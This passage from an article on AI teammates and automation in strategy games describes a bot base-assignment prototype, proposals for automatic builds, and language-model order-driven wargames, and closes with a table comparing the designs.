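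Every three seconds, the system assigns each bot a base. A neural network, trained on about 22,500 battles between people, estimates how each vehicle would fare at each base, including whether it would survive and how long it would take to get there. The system combines these estimates with hand-set terms, such as penalties for distance and for changing targets, to score every pairing of bot and base. It then finds the assignment with the best total score, subject to limits on how many bots may go to one base. A base that human players already cover gets fewer bots. In one example, a bot heads for its second-nearest base because the situation there outweighs the longer drive.

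The researchers put these bots on opposite teams from ordinary ones, which went to the nearest base. The team with the new bots won 281 of 410 battles (68.5%). Two simpler versions, which used the network's estimates without the hand-set terms, won 65.8% and 63.5% in separate tests. The experiment shows that choosing objectives sensibly beats always going to the nearest one. It doesn't show how much the hand-set terms added to the network, because the differences between the three versions are small enough to be due to chance.

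This is a research prototype, and the released game does not use it. The bots can't take commands from their human teammates or talk to them. They respond only to where people are, so if a player plans to leave a base to ambush the enemy elsewhere, the bots will treat the base as covered until the player goes. A good human teammate would ask about the plan or at least hear it. Adding spoken orders like F.A.C.U.L.'s would let players tell the bots their plans.

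### Proposals for a full RTS assistant

Fango, who had criticised Battle Aces, suggested in the same thread that designers help beginners by making bad macro more effective instead of removing macro. Some team battle games already offer optional automatic equipment purchases and ability choices, and an RTS game could similarly follow an automatic build. Units would appear and grow into an army without the player's input, and they could use their special abilities without orders. Fango wrote that competitive players "will obviously turn it off".

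That prediction depends on how good the automation is. If it plays worse than an expert, as BuddyBot did, experts will switch it off and the top level of the game will stay as it was. If it builds every worker without delay, experts will have to use it to keep up, and the game will change for everyone. To prevent that, a studio would have to deliberately keep the program worse than good players and say so, or keep it out of ranked matches. The automatic build also has to stop at the right time, or players will be unable to save for a new base, as happened in Blizzard's internal test.

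Hobbyists and small studios have instead designed games around orders. Szigeti, who advises start-up studios, is building a wargame called Kill Chain: Command by Intent, in which players write orders in their own words and both sides' turns happen at the same time. One of his orders tells a flight of jets to attack an enemy radar before an armoured column advances. In the first version, a language model ran the whole game from one long prompt, but such models lose track of the facts over 15 or 20 turns. He therefore added a conventional program that enforces the rules and decides what happens, while the language model only interprets the order and plans its details. The demo works but often breaks. Szigeti says he doesn't know yet whether the genre would be better with "better commanding" in place of faster clicking.

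The Steam page for Command by Voice: World Conquest describes an unreleased single-player game in which the player rules a country by speaking or typing orders. A program turns these into policies, spending, diplomacy and war. Players can also write their own decrees, though the page doesn't explain how the game decides whether a decree works. The developers would consider multiplayer only after finishing the single-player game.

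Both projects avoid the delay that affects spoken orders in an RTS game. Kill Chain gives the program a turn to compute its response. An assistant for StarCraft would need something like Fango's automatic build to keep the base running and a fast interpreter, such as F.A.C.U.L.'s small model, for orders during a battle.

### How the designs compare

The designs differ in who starts an action, how much the program may infer, whether opponents have the same help, and whether the program changes the game or assists within it.

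| Design | Who starts an action | What the program infers | Do opponents have it? | New game or aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashes II | Player, but defence and replacing losses can be automatic | Formation, nearby targets | Yes | Game built around it |
| Battle Aces | Game runs the base, player commands the army | Almost nothing | Yes | New game |
| BuddyBot | Program | What the base needs next | Opponents are computers | Aid |
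| ARBO | Player | Whatever the order leaves out | Unclear | New game |
| F.A.C.U.L. | Player | The action and object meant | Unclear | Aid |
| Wargaming's prototype | Program, every three seconds | Which base matters most | Not in the tests | Aid |
| Fango's automatic build | Program | What to build | Yes, if they want it | Aid |

An assistant that waits for orders can't help a player who forgets to give them, because the player has to remember to say "build a worker" just as they would have to remember to press a key. Spoken orders are therefore more useful for tasks that the player has thought of but can't carry out in time. For tasks the player forgets, the program has to act without being asked, as BuddyBot and the Armies in Ashes II do.

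Programs that start actions themselves are easier to trust if they infer little. When a unit in Ashes II moves up to help a neighbour, the player could have predicted the move and can reverse it with one order. A program that decides which base to attack commits the team to a plan, and the vehicles may be halfway there before the player notices. The player then needs to know why it chose that base to decide whether to overrule it. Wargaming's developers have a tool that shows how much each part of the score contributed, but they built it for designers, not players.

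Giving every player the same assistant makes a game fair but can still leave it unbalanced. The designers of Ashes II and Battle Aces set each unit's price and strength knowing what the program would do. Someone who adds an assistant to an existing game has to work with units and maps balanced for manual control. The *Ashes II Dev Journal* gives an early example of a mismatch between missions and controls from The Crescent Hawk's Revenge, a game about giant fighting machines. The player commanded up to twelve machines in three groups of four. They could steer each machine in the first group individually, but could order the other two only as groups and had to hope the machines would go roughly where they should. The missions were hard, and damage carried over from one to the next, so players needed precise control but had it over only a third of their force.

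The developers of Ashes II concluded that the fights have to suit the controls. They designed battles in which getting the artillery to a narrow pass early matters more than where each gun stands, and they let players order single units when exact position does matter. In StarCraft, one Stalker or one well-placed shell often decides a battle, and an assistant that commanded armies there as loosely as the old game's second and third groups would lose many battles.
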